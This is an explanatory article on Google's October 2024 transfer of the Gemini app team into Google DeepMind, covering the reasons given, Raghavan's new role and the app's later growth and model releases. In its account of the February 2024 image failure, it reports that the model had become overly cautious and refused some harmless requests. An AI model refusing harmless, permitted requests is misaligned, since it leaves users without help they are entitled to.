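# Google's October 2024 move of the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind

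## What did Google move in October 2024, and who ran what before and after?

On 17 October 2024, Google moved the team that builds its consumer chatbot, the Gemini app, from the Knowledge and Information (K and I) division to Google DeepMind. K and I runs Search and advertising. Google DeepMind is the company's main artificial intelligence unit, which Demis Hassabis then led. Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of K and I, became Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox, a member of his leadership team, took over the division.

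Gemini is the name of both a family of AI models and an app. Google trains the models and uses them in Search and other products. The Gemini app, called Bard until February 2024, is a chatbot that lets people use the models directly. Before the October move, Google DeepMind built the models and Google's Knowledge & Information division (K&I) built the app. The two teams shared no manager below Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. This split originated in the years when Google had two AI laboratories.

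### Two laboratories and a chatbot

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. DeepMind stayed in the United Kingdom and ran as an independent unit until 2023, according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. Jeff Dean had co-founded a second Google laboratory, Google Brain, which was part of the company's general research division, Google Research.

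Bard came from the product side of the company. Google opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, initially running on a smaller version of LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, as Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023) reported. Sissie Hsiao, a vice president for product, and Eli Collins, a vice president for research, signed the announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023). Hsiao also ran Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, and that month she turned much of the Assistant unit towards the chatbot. Android Authority, citing CNBC's account of her memo, reported that Amar Subramanya, an Assistant engineering vice president, now led Bard's engineering, and that Peeyush Ranjan was moving from Google's commerce organisation to fill a gap in Assistant. Assistant and commerce both reported to Raghavan, so his division supplied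 much of the chatbot's management.

On 20 April 2023, a month after Bard opened, Pichai merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Pichai and Hassabis set out the new lines of authority in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit. Dean became chief scientist to both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai. His first assignment was a series of multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. These became the Gemini models. James Manyika, who already ran a group on technology and society, took over what remained of Google Research.

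The merger did include part of Bard's management. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, his own note to staff, Hassabis (2023) said that Collins would join his leadership team as vice president of product. But the team that built Bard still reported to Hsiao, and Hsiao to Raghavan, so the chatbot remained separate from the newly merged laboratory.

### The regrouping of April 2024

A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that every team building AI models in Google Research would also join Google DeepMind. Training large models takes enormous computing power, and he wanted that work in one place, with a single point of access for product divisions that needed models. Google Research kept three fields: computing systems (including quantum computing), the foundations of machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

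In the same memo, Pichai moved Google Research's responsible-AI teams, which work on the safety and fairness of AI systems, into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who train the models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group, where it was putting more money into testing. Pichai did not mention the Gemini app's image failure of two months earlier. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he had rebuked his staff over that failure.

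The memo also created Platforms and Devices, a division that would matter in October. Silicon Republic's *Google goes all in with AI as it merges research teams* reported that the division combined Google's "devices and services" and "platforms and ecosystems" teams. It covers Android, the Chrome browser, Pixel phones and home hardware, and heise online's *All about AI* named Rick Osterloh, until then the head of devices and services, as its leader. A week later, in Google's *Q1 earnings call*, Pichai presented these steps to investors as one effort to simplify the company's structure so that it could move faster.

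After April, Google DeepMind had the models, the people who trained them and the responsible-AI staff from Research, but it did not have the Gemini app.

### The memo of 17 October 2024

In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) called the October changes the next step after the creation of Google DeepMind and of Platforms and Devices. He wrote that he and Raghavan had worked out together how to restructure K and I.

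Pichai first announced that Hsiao's Gemini app team would join Google DeepMind under Hassabis, because the app is "the direct consumer interface to the latest and greatest Gemini models". He expected better feedback between the two groups and faster release of new models in the app, and he hoped to build on the app's momentum. He also expected more efficient post-training, which follows a model's first large training run and uses examples, ratings and rewards to shape how it answers. He gave no headcount, budget or measure for judging the move. Hsiao kept her team and would now answer to Hassabis, according to Mobile World Live, which gave her title as vice president and general manager of Gemini experiences and Google Assistant. Josh Woodward later replaced her. The app was still part of Google DeepMind in August 2026, when Hassabis handed leadership of the unit to Koray Kavukcuoglu, as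 Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

The second item split up Hsiao's former area by moving the Assistant teams that worked on devices and the home to Platforms and Devices, closer to the phones and speakers they wrote software for. Google had staffed Bard partly by redirecting the Assistant unit in 2023, but the chatbot now went to Google DeepMind, which makes the models. Pichai did not say where any remaining Assistant work would go.

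Raghavan left the division "in parallel" with the other changes. Pichai described the move as Raghavan's own decision to return to his "computer science roots" after twelve years of leading teams at Google. As chief technologist, Raghavan would have no product division and would work with Pichai and other senior managers on technical direction. Some people outside the company were skeptical of Pichai's account. Search Engine Roundtable's *Nick Fox New Lead Of Google Search; Replaced Prabhakar Raghavan* (2024) remarked that many people were surprised he had lasted so long, given the bad press and the internal documents released through the US Justice Department's case. That is an outsider's impression and does not establish whose idea the change was.

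Fox became senior vice president for K and I, which Pichai defined as Search, Ads, Geo (chiefly Google Maps) and Commerce. The table shows each team's chain of managers before and after the announcement. The heads of the three divisions all report to Pichai.

| Product or team | Before 17 October 2024 | After 17 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Hassabis, Google DeepMind |
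| Gemini app | Hsiao, under Raghavan, K and I | Hsiao, under Hassabis, Google DeepMind |
| Assistant for devices and home | Hsiao, under Raghavan, K and I | Osterloh, Platforms and Devices |
| Search, including AI Overviews | Reid, under Raghavan, K and I | Reid, under Fox, K and I |
| Ads, Geo and Commerce | Raghavan, K and I | Fox, K and I |

### What Fox took over, and what stayed in Search

Liz Reid ran Search before and after the October memo, which changed her boss from Raghavan to Fox. News reports often shortened Fox's appointment to "head of Search", as Search Engine Roundtable did in its first sentence. Reid had joined Google in 2003 as one of the first engineers on its local search product, and had led the core search experience for some years. In March 2024, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Changes* (2024) reported that Google was putting all of Search under her, including the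 teams responsible for quality and ranking. She continued to report to Raghavan at that point. In December 2024, Kopytoff's *Google's search chief makes a case for optimism* (2024) still identified her as Google's vice president of search, and Google's *Featured authors*, a list of company leaders, named her as head of Search in August 2026.

Fox's job was much larger than Search. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* quoted Miles Kruppa of the Wall Street Journal, who called what Raghavan was leaving "the company's core moneymaking business". That business is as much advertising as the search engine that carries the ads. Fox already knew most of the division. He had been at Google since July 2003, and Pichai credited him with work on ads, shopping, travel and payments, and on product and design for Search and Assistant.

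Search's own AI features did not move either. The main one in October 2024 was AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above ordinary search results, which K&I had launched under Raghavan. AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search that came later, also belongs to Search. Both run on Gemini models, so Search depends on Google DeepMind for its models much as the app does, though K&I runs Search. After the October move, Hassabis oversaw the Gemini app, while Fox oversaw Search, a much older and more profitable product through which the public also uses Gemini.

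Raghavan's division had grown out of an earlier attempt to put teams that depended on each other under one manager. He had run ads and commerce since 2018 and added Search and Assistant in 2020, according to siliconindia's *Google Welcomes Prabhakar Raghavan as New Chief Technologist*. The Information reported in 2020 that staff who wanted to test shopping features on the search home page sometimes had to wait for the search team's approval, and that having a single boss might remove the delay. The combined organisation had about 20,000 people. *Google is replacing the exec in charge of Search and ads* (Roth, 2024) lists Raghavan's responsibilities just before the October announcement as Search, Assistant, Geo, Ads, Commerce, Payments and the Gemini app. Putting Bard in his division made sense in early 2023 because the Assistant staff were there. Once Google DeepMind was training a new family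 of models for the chatbot, the team that the app most needed to work with was in another division.

### Raghavan as chief technologist

Raghavan was still Google's chief technologist in August 2026, when his author page on the company's blog, *Prabhakar Raghavan, Chief Technologist*, described him as a partner to the chief executive on technical direction. His title is easy to confuse with that of Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure.

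It is hard to say how much influence Raghavan has had, because advice to a chief executive leaves little public trace. His published work since 2024 is easier to follow and is in theoretical computer science, the field he came from. Google Research's *Prabhakar Raghavan* lists fourteen years at IBM Research, the founding of Yahoo! Labs and two widely used textbooks, one on randomized algorithms and one on information retrieval. His co-authors on the recent papers, Ansh Nagda and Abhradeep Thakurta, work at Google DeepMind. They use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, a scoring procedure ranks the versions, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round.

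In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (September 2025), Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to tighten the known limits on how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer to a hard problem. One of their problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide a network's nodes into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Earlier researchers had proved that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best possible count is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. Nagda et al. lowered that figure to 98.7%. For the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points, they proved that guaranteeing a tour within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest is NP-hard. The previous factor was 117/116.

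These proofs depend on "gadgets", small structures that translate part of a problem known to be hard into part of the problem under study. People have usually designed gadgets by hand. AlphaEvolve found a 19-variable gadget for MAX-4-CUT and rewrote the program that checks candidates to run about 10,000 times faster. The researchers then checked the final gadgets with the original, slower method (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025, *AI as a research partner*).

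A second paper, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026), followed in March 2026 and raised the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every network of n nodes contains either r nodes that are all linked to one another or s nodes with no links among them. Finding a network of n nodes with neither pattern proves that the number is at least n + 1. Five of the nine bounds rose by one, and the largest increase was for R(4, 19), from 213 to 219. Earlier bounds had mostly come from search programs that people wrote for a handful of cases at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve wrote the search programs for all nine.

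Raghavan's hosts introduced him as Google's chief technologist when he spoke at Rice University in 2026. He said that AI already helps with mathematical research and that checking the proofs it generates remains a bottleneck, according to Rice's *Google's chief technologist delivers talk at Rice on role of AI*.

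## Why did Google make the change?

Google moved the Gemini app mainly so that the people who build the chatbot would report to the same manager as the people who train its models. Pichai's memo and outside reporting both give this reason, but they differ on why the move was urgent. Pichai wrote only about future gains. Journalists who spoke to Google employees heard about an embarrassing failure in February 2024 and a race to catch OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some also described DeepMind's head as having little say over what happened to his models once they left the lab.

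### The four stated reasons

Pichai gave his reasons in one sentence: better feedback loops, faster deployment of new models, more efficient post-training, and product momentum. He did not explain how the move would help with any of these, but most of the mechanisms are easy to infer.

The app team can see which answers users rate badly, which ones they ask the chatbot to redo and where they give up. Researchers who train models work largely from test scores. In a feedback loop, what the app team sees shapes what the researchers do next, but someone can delay or drop a complaint at each handover between them.

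Deploying a finished model in a chatbot takes time because someone must first check how it behaves with the app's own instructions and safety filters, whether it works with the app's other features, and whether Google has enough computing capacity to run it for everyone. If the app team doesn't see the model until the researchers have finished it, these checks start late. A combined unit can start them while the model is still in training, and one manager can set the release date.

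One argument for the move is that it would reduce duplicated work in post-training. Google DeepMind's models also serve Search and other products, but a chatbot has needs that a search summary does not, such as a conversational tone and a sense of when to ask the user a question. Two teams adjusting models for different purposes may pay for similar ratings twice or undo each other's changes. A single team can work from a shared set of examples and ratings.

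"Product momentum" is the vaguest of the four. It amounts to saying that the app was already doing well, and perhaps that more users would bring more feedback. Pichai opened the memo with a different success, NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads and can turn them into a podcast. Platformer pointed out that a small team in Google's labs division had started NotebookLM out of curiosity about what users needed. That makes it an awkward example for his argument, because a product team could evidently do good work with Google's AI without belonging to Google DeepMind.

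The same reasoning seems to apply to AI Overviews, which also run on Gemini models, yet Google left them in Search. Pichai did not say why, but it is probably because AI Overviews share a page with ranked results and advertisements, so the people who make them need the search engineers at least as much as the model trainers. Google could not put every pair of teams that depend on each other under one manager, and in October 2024 it chose to combine the Gemini app team with the model trainers.

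### How a complaint reaches the model

To see what the change could do, suppose users ask the app which of two phone plans is cheaper, and it gives them four paragraphs on how to choose a plan before it names one. Many of them press the thumbs-down button.

Under the old arrangement, an analyst on Hsiao's team notices the pattern. The team can add a line to the standing instructions that the app sends to the model with each question, telling it to answer first and explain afterwards. That fixes the answers about phone plans, but the problem keeps appearing elsewhere because it comes from post-training, when the people rating the model's practice answers tended to prefer long ones. Only Google DeepMind can change that. So the app team writes up the problem and sends it to the post-training group, which also has requests from other products and its own research goals. If the group gives the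 complaint low priority, the app team can appeal to Hsiao, and Hsiao to Raghavan, but neither of them manages the researchers. Pichai does, but he is several levels up and unlikely to take on such a small problem, so the app team has to negotiate with the post-training group or wait.

After the move, the complaint goes to the same researchers, but Hassabis or one of his deputies can decide how much it matters. The work itself is no shorter, because somebody still has to write better example answers, ask raters to compare long and short versions, adjust the rewards, retrain the model and check that it has not become curt with people who want detail. Any time saved comes from less waiting and arguing, and Pichai did not say how much of either there had been. The shorter route to the trainers also carries a risk, because users sometimes mark down correct answers they dislike, and those ratings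 arrive faster too.

### The image failure of February 2024

A failure in the app eight months earlier had shown what could go wrong between the two divisions. At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to the app, including images of people. By 21 February, users were posting the results on social media. People who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got a racially diverse group, and the app added non-white figures to pictures of the American Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup. Gizmodo (2024) also mentioned Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google disabled the tool on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

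The next day Raghavan (2024) apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog. The tuning did not exclude cases where a range was plainly wrong, such as requests for a particular historical group. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had meant the app to refuse images of any group.

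That explains the pictures, but not how they got past Google's testing. Alex Heath of The Verge had asked people at the company, and when the app moved in October, he repeated his conclusion in *How Google is changing to compete with ChatGPT* (2024) that the bad responses slipped through because everyone felt rushed to ship. His main evidence was that the pictures came from an older text-to-image model, not Gemini, which Google had attached to the app to release the feature sooner. Raghavan's post supports part of this, since he named the image model as Imagen 2, but he didn't mention a rush. An outside observer quoted in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* similarly guessed that the problem was solvable, but that the staff had probably lacked the resources to solve it in the time available.

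Heath also heard of a "lack of alignment" between Hassabis's researchers, who built the models, and Raghavan's organisation, which put them into products. TheWrap's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*, a profile from the weeks after the failure, blamed it largely on organisational dysfunction. Neither account describes a particular meeting or decision where the two sides diverged, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from poor coordination and how much from haste.

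The aftermath showed how blurred responsibility for the app had become. Raghavan, whose division ran it, wrote the apology, but three days later Hassabis said on stage at a trade show in Barcelona that Google had taken the feature down and hoped to restore it within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). According to Platformer, the feature stayed down for months. In a note to employees that NPR reviewed and Michigan Public (2024) carried, Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, more testing and "structural changes".

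In early March Hassabis was more pointed with his own staff. Jon Victor of The Information reported, citing one person who heard the remarks, that Hassabis told a meeting that their unit was responsible for building Google's underlying AI technology, while others at the company were in charge of putting it in front of billions of users. He added that employees across Google would communicate better. He could hardly have offered more, since he did not manage the people responsible for the products. He told TheWrap in an interview that he was still on the research side and did not sit in product meetings.

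### Failures, ChatGPT and control

Employees told Heath that one aim of the October move was to avoid blunders like the one in February. That is reasonably good evidence, and it fits Pichai's promise of structural changes, though he never tied that promise to this move. The timing is a little odd, because Pichai regrouped Google's AI teams in April, two months after the failure, but left the app where it was. If the images had been reason enough on their own, April would have been the natural time to move the app too.

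It is also unclear whether the move would fix the problem. A shared manager can get two teams to work toward the same goals but can't so easily prevent haste, and Pichai promised faster deployment as one of the benefits. A joint team that ships sooner might test better because it includes the people who know the model, or it might repeat February's mistake because fewer people are in a position to object. The outcome would depend on how much time its managers allowed for testing.

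Outside writers most readily cited competition as the motive. A Reuters report carried by Q95.7 described the move as a way to put Google in a better position in the generative AI race, and Heath mentioned ChatGPT in his headline. Pichai named no rival in the memo, though he wrote that AI moves faster than any earlier technology. This motive is hard to separate from the official ones, since a company trying to catch a competitor would also want the quicker releases and better feedback he listed. Hassabis has been blunter about competition in general. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said in an interview covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune.

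Still, competition does not explain why Google gave the app team to Hassabis. Heath compared the move with a change at Meta earlier in 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg put the company's AI research group, FAIR, into the product division run by Chris Cox. Both changes brought research and product teams closer together, but Google put the product team under the head of its research laboratory. It could have followed Meta and given Raghavan more authority over the researchers who served his products.

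One explanation is that Hassabis asked for it. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, published in August 2026, says he demanded more control after the image failure and won it, but names no source. There is some evidence from 2024 that he wanted control, though not that he demanded it. The summary at the head of The Information's article called control the one thing he lacked and the thing he wanted most. Nearly all the people who knew him and spoke to TheWrap wanted to know whether Google would let him push dramatic changes through its products.

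Other evidence suggests that Hassabis was less eager for the job. He told TheWrap that he could do management but that it was not his passion. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who said that he handed the management of the Gemini models to deputies soon after getting the project started in 2023. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking who said that he struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive. These last two accounts are somewhat weaker evidence about 2024, because they date from the week or so after he gave up running the laboratory, when people were looking for signs that he had never much wanted to run it. He could also have resented having no say when a product embarrassed his laboratory without wanting to run that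 product from day to day. He probably did want more authority in 2024, but only The Next Web reports that he demanded it and got it.

Platformer's writer had heard that people inside Google had long expected the move as a further step in an effort, begun in earnest with the 2023 merger of the two laboratories, to bring research and product closer together so that both could work faster. Bloomberg Law's *Google Adds Gemini Team to DeepMind in AI Streamlining Push* (2024) likewise presented the move as the continuation of a plan to consolidate Google's AI groups. The two earlier regroupings support this account. But "long expected" could mean since February, so Platformer's report does not rule out the image failure as a cause. Most likely, Google was already heading this way, and the failure gave Pichai a strong argument for going further and made Hassabis more willing to take on the team.

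### Why did Raghavan leave?

Raghavan gave up his division on the day it lost the Gemini app, but Pichai treated the two events as separate. He presented the departure as Raghavan's own choice and credited him with growth across Search, Maps, Shopping and advertising. Companies also write warm memos about executives they have eased out, but they do not usually let someone they are dismissing help plan the new structure, as Pichai said Raghavan had.

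Journalists who followed Google closely made light of Raghavan's new post as chief technologist but did not call it a punishment. Platformer described it as a sinecure he had earned, and said that anyone who had run Google's core business for four years would long for a grand title and no real duties. Heath wrote that Google gives titles like that to people who are tired and have made it billions. Neither cited anyone who knew Raghavan's reasons.

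He had reasons to be tired. Many users believed that the quality of Google's search results was declining. When the company launched AI Overviews widely in May 2024, the feature's answers included advice to put non-toxic glue on pizza to make the cheese stick and to eat one to three rocks a day. The rock advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The errors continued into October. Platformer described an AI Overview, widely shared the week before the memo, that confused salad dressing with wound dressing. In August 2024, a federal judge had also ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

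Google was doing better commercially. In July it had reported quarterly advertising revenue of $64.62 billion, though analysts expected its share of American search advertising to fall below half in 2025, for the first time in over a decade. The executive responsible for that revenue does not seem an obvious candidate for dismissal.

Any link between these troubles and Raghavan's departure is inferred from timing. Platformer's writer said they had made him wonder whether Google would make major changes, but he acknowledged that executives come and go. One search marketer quoted by PPC Land speculated about whether the change was related to the antitrust trial.

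Search Engine Roundtable's remark about Raghavan also mentioned the documents from that case. The publicity may have worn on him. But Heath noted that Fox also appeared frequently in the internal emails about the Search business that came out in discovery, so promoting him would have been a strange way to distance Search from those emails.

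## Did the Gemini app improve under Google DeepMind?

The app did improve. After October 2024 it usually got new models on the day Google announced them, and its monthly users rose from 90 million to more than a billion in 22 months. It is much harder to say how much of this the move caused. Google was also training better models, putting the app on more devices and giving away subscriptions. Search's own AI product reached an equally large audience, even though Search stayed outside Google DeepMind. In 2026, Google DeepMind's models fell behind those of its rivals.

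### How quickly new models reached the app

Faster deployment is the easiest of Pichai's four promises to check. Google's *Release Notes* (2026), which log changes to the app, show when each model arrived, up to July 2026. The table compares those dates with the dates of Google's announcements. The entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro relies on press reports.

| Model | Announced | First in the app | Gap | Who got it first |
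|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 6 Dec 2023 | 6 Dec 2023 | None | All users, in English |
| 1.0 Ultra | 6 Dec 2023 | 8 Feb 2024 | 64 days | Subscribers |
| 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 89 days | Subscribers |
| 1.5 Flash | 14 May 2024 | 25 July 2024 | 72 days | All users |
| *App moves to Google DeepMind* | *17 Oct 2024* | | | |
| 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 11 Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2024 | None | All users |
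| 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 Mar 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | None | Subscribers; all users four days later |
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | None | All users |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026 | None | All users |
| 3.5 Pro | May 2026 | Not by 12 Aug 2026 | About 12 weeks or more | – |
| 4 Argon | 30 Sept 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 days | Subscribers |

Before the move, new models normally took two or three months to reach the Gemini app. For more than a year afterward, there were no such waits. Google seems to have kept its promise of faster launches, but this is not strong evidence that the move was responsible, because the old arrangement had also produced a same-day launch, of Gemini 1.0 Pro in December 2023.

 

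Google had also become more willing to release unfinished models, which it could have done under the old structure too. The first versions of 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro carried an "experimental" label and a warning that they might make mistakes, and 2.0 Flash did not become the app's standard model until 30 January 2025, 50 days after its debut. Google chooses when to announce a model, so it can close the gap between announcement and release by announcing later. 2.0 Flash arrived only eight weeks after Pichai's memo, so much of the work on it must already have been done.

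The promises of better feedback and more efficient post-training are harder to check, because Google's log lists similar improvements before and after the move. In August 2024 Google credited user feedback and further training for a better 1.5 Pro, and on 2 October, two weeks before the memo, it gave subscribers a version tuned for chat. After the move, the app got a version of 2.0 Flash with a more natural conversational style in April 2025 and a version of 2.5 Flash with better-organised answers in September. In August 2025 Google added a search box for old chats, one of the features users had requested most. It also described Gemini 3's answers as more concise, the kind of fix needed for the phone-plan complaint. The two divisions were evidently already passing feedback to each other before the move, and the log doesn't record whether they did so faster afterwards.

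### From Hsiao to Woodward

At a strategy meeting on 18 December 2024, about two months after the move, Pichai told staff that scaling the Gemini app for consumers would be "our biggest focus next year", according to *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’* (Ma, 2024). He saw strong momentum in the previous few months but admitted that Google still had a gap to close.

Less than four months later, on 2 April 2025, Google replaced Hsiao with Josh Woodward, who also kept his job as head of Google Labs, the division behind NotebookLM. Hassabis told staff that the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app" (Albergotti, 2025, *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*). When Woodward took over, Gemini 2.5 had just topped several benchmarks, but the chatbot drew roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's web traffic, according to Similarweb figures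 in Maginative's *Josh Woodward, Head of Google Labs, Takes Charge of Gemini App*.

Albergotti thought the appointment showed that the products built around AI models now mattered as much as the models. He cited the previous week, when Gemini 2.5 got less attention than a new OpenAI image generator that people were sharing widely on social media.

Five months later, on 26 August 2025, Google gave the app its own viral image model, soon widely known as Nano Banana. It could edit a photograph on request, combine several pictures and keep a person's face looking the same from one image to the next. This was a recovery for an app whose pictures of people had embarrassed the company 18 months earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, attributed a rise of about 65% in Alphabet's share price by the end of 2025 to Nano Banana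 and Gemini 3. But many other things move a share price, so it is a poor guide to whether the app improved.

Gemini 3 Pro followed in November and went to every user on its first day. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the model outperformed its rivals, and that its success and the app's rapid growth pushed OpenAI to declare an internal "code red". The app had its best stretch so far under the new structure. Woodward deserves some credit for the product, but the model that made the greatest difference came from researchers he did not manage.

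### How many people use the app

The earliest user figures come from a slide that emerged in the antitrust case over Google Search. Schoon's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing* gives the slide's numbers for October 2024, the month of the move, and March 2025. Kanchwala's *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* gives the figure for October 2025. Pichai announced 950 million monthly active users in July 2026, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). The app passed a billion the next month, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

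| Date | Monthly users | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | – |
| March 2025 | 350 million | 52 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million | 43 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million | 33 million |
| 11 August 2026 | More than 1 billion | Too short a period to average |

These numbers may not all count the same thing. Schoon could not tell whether the court figures included people who used Gemini inside Gmail and other Google products. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* presumed that they covered only the chatbot, and noted that Google had an incentive to look small in court. Google had an incentive to look large when it announced a billion users, a total that it based on use of the app across its "ecosystem", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. Some of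 the growth after March 2025 could therefore come from a change in counting.

Comparisons with rivals are even rougher. In spring 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed at least 500 million weekly users for ChatGPT, compared with Gemini's 350 million monthly users. A weekly count leaves out people who come only once or twice a month, so the real gap was wider than the difference between these figures. Meta AI had nearly 500 million monthly users as early as September 2024, but Meta, like Google, could put its assistant in front of people already using its other products.

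The daily figures are a better guide to whether people liked the app. It had 9 million daily users in October 2024 and 35 million in March 2025, a tenth of the monthly total both times, so the average user opened it on about three days a month. The app had gained many users, but they weren't using it more often. Later they seem to have done so. Daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while monthly users probably did not, since they had already reached 350 million by March 2025. More frequent use is better evidence of a better product than the monthly total.

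### The missed dates of 2026

Google's lead with Gemini 3 was short. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month, but missed that deadline and another in mid-July. Nolan counted three missed deadlines. Two people told Cai that Google had held the model back after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding. Google still had not released it on 12 August, the day after Pichai announced a billion users.

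The app still received new models in the meantime, as Google kept releasing smaller Flash models, including 3.6 Flash in July. Micah Hill-Smith, head of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, considered 3.6 Flash the strongest model Google had shipped, but it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on his firm's overall index. He also told Nolan that Google lagged significantly on tests of coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision.

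Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to give coding enough priority. One said this failure dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI on chat. If so, the attention that helped the Gemini app may have contributed to the delays. The neglect of coding eventually mattered to consumers too, because rivals were turning their coding tools into assistants that could organise files or draft documents for people who never write code.

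Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for coding. Four said that Google's bureaucracy made it slower than its rivals to release models. These are anonymous complaints from a bad summer, and Google declined to comment on them to Reuters. But a company spokesperson conceded to Nolan that Google needed to improve in coding, and Pichai had told investors that he would expand its computing capacity. The October 2024 move put the app and the models under one manager, but the complaints suggest that the model builders still had to compete for chips and agree among themselves.

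*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September and listed coding first among its uses. The model reached the app's paying users on 13 October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Three more models followed in the autumn. According to a Google post reprinted in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), by early December everyone could use Hydrogen, a fast model, in the app, while Neon, a stronger one, required a Pro or Ultra subscription. Carbon, the strongest of the three, was open only to Ultra subscribers, whose plans start at $100 a month. A year earlier, Google had given everyone Gemini 3 Pro on the day of its release.

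### What else could explain the growth?

The timing makes it hard to credit either the move or the models with most of the app's growth. Monthly users nearly quadrupled between October 2024 and March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared only at the end of that period, and Woodward's appointment, Nano Banana and Gemini 3 all came later. The move came at the start, but a change of management is unlikely to explain most of a 260 million user increase in five months.

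Distribution through platforms that Google DeepMind didn't control is a more likely cause. By August 2024, users of most Android phones could open Gemini by holding the power button. Google launched a separate iPhone app on 14 November 2024 and added Gemini to more of its business and school subscriptions four days later. It later replaced Assistant with Gemini in Android Auto and added Gemini to the Chrome browser.

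In May 2025 Google also offered students in Indonesia, Japan, Britain and Brazil the app's paid version free until July 2026, and in August it offered a free year to students in the United States and South Korea. These offers could have attracted many users regardless of the model's quality, though Google can more fairly take credit for those who stayed.

In July 2026, Pichai attributed the app's growth to new features, such as the Daily Brief, which summarises a user's messages and calendar, and Spark, an assistant that carries out tasks. These features cannot account for much of the 950 million users, because Google had begun releasing them only two months earlier, at first only to paying subscribers in the United States and a group of testers. The app also kept growing while Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, so the number of users does not closely track how Google's best model compares with its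 rivals.

AI Mode, the Search product that stayed in Knowledge and Information, offers a rough comparison for how the Gemini app would have done without the move. AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026, when the app was still at 950 million. It had the advantage of being built into the world's most popular search engine, but that supports distribution as an explanation for growth, since a Google AI product with access to enough existing users could reach a billion people without joining Google DeepMind.

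Search also got the newest models quickly. Google released Carbon on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and Ultra subscribers had it in AI Mode within the week. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers had it there by 15 November, although Google's December post still listed only Ultra. Hydrogen went to everyone in both the app and Search. The app had a small advantage with two other models. The December post listed Neon for the app but not for Search, and a new voice model that Google announced on 2 December was already in the app while Search was still rolling it out.

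This comparison covers only a few weeks in late 2026. By then Kavukcuoglu had spent more than a year in a company-wide job building Gemini into Google's products, which may have shortened the wait for Search. The app may have gained more from being part of Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2025, when it went from waiting months for a new model to getting it on the day of release. By the time of Gemini 4, being part of Google DeepMind seems to have gotten the app the model a few weeks sooner at most.

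## Who has controlled Google's AI research and products since?

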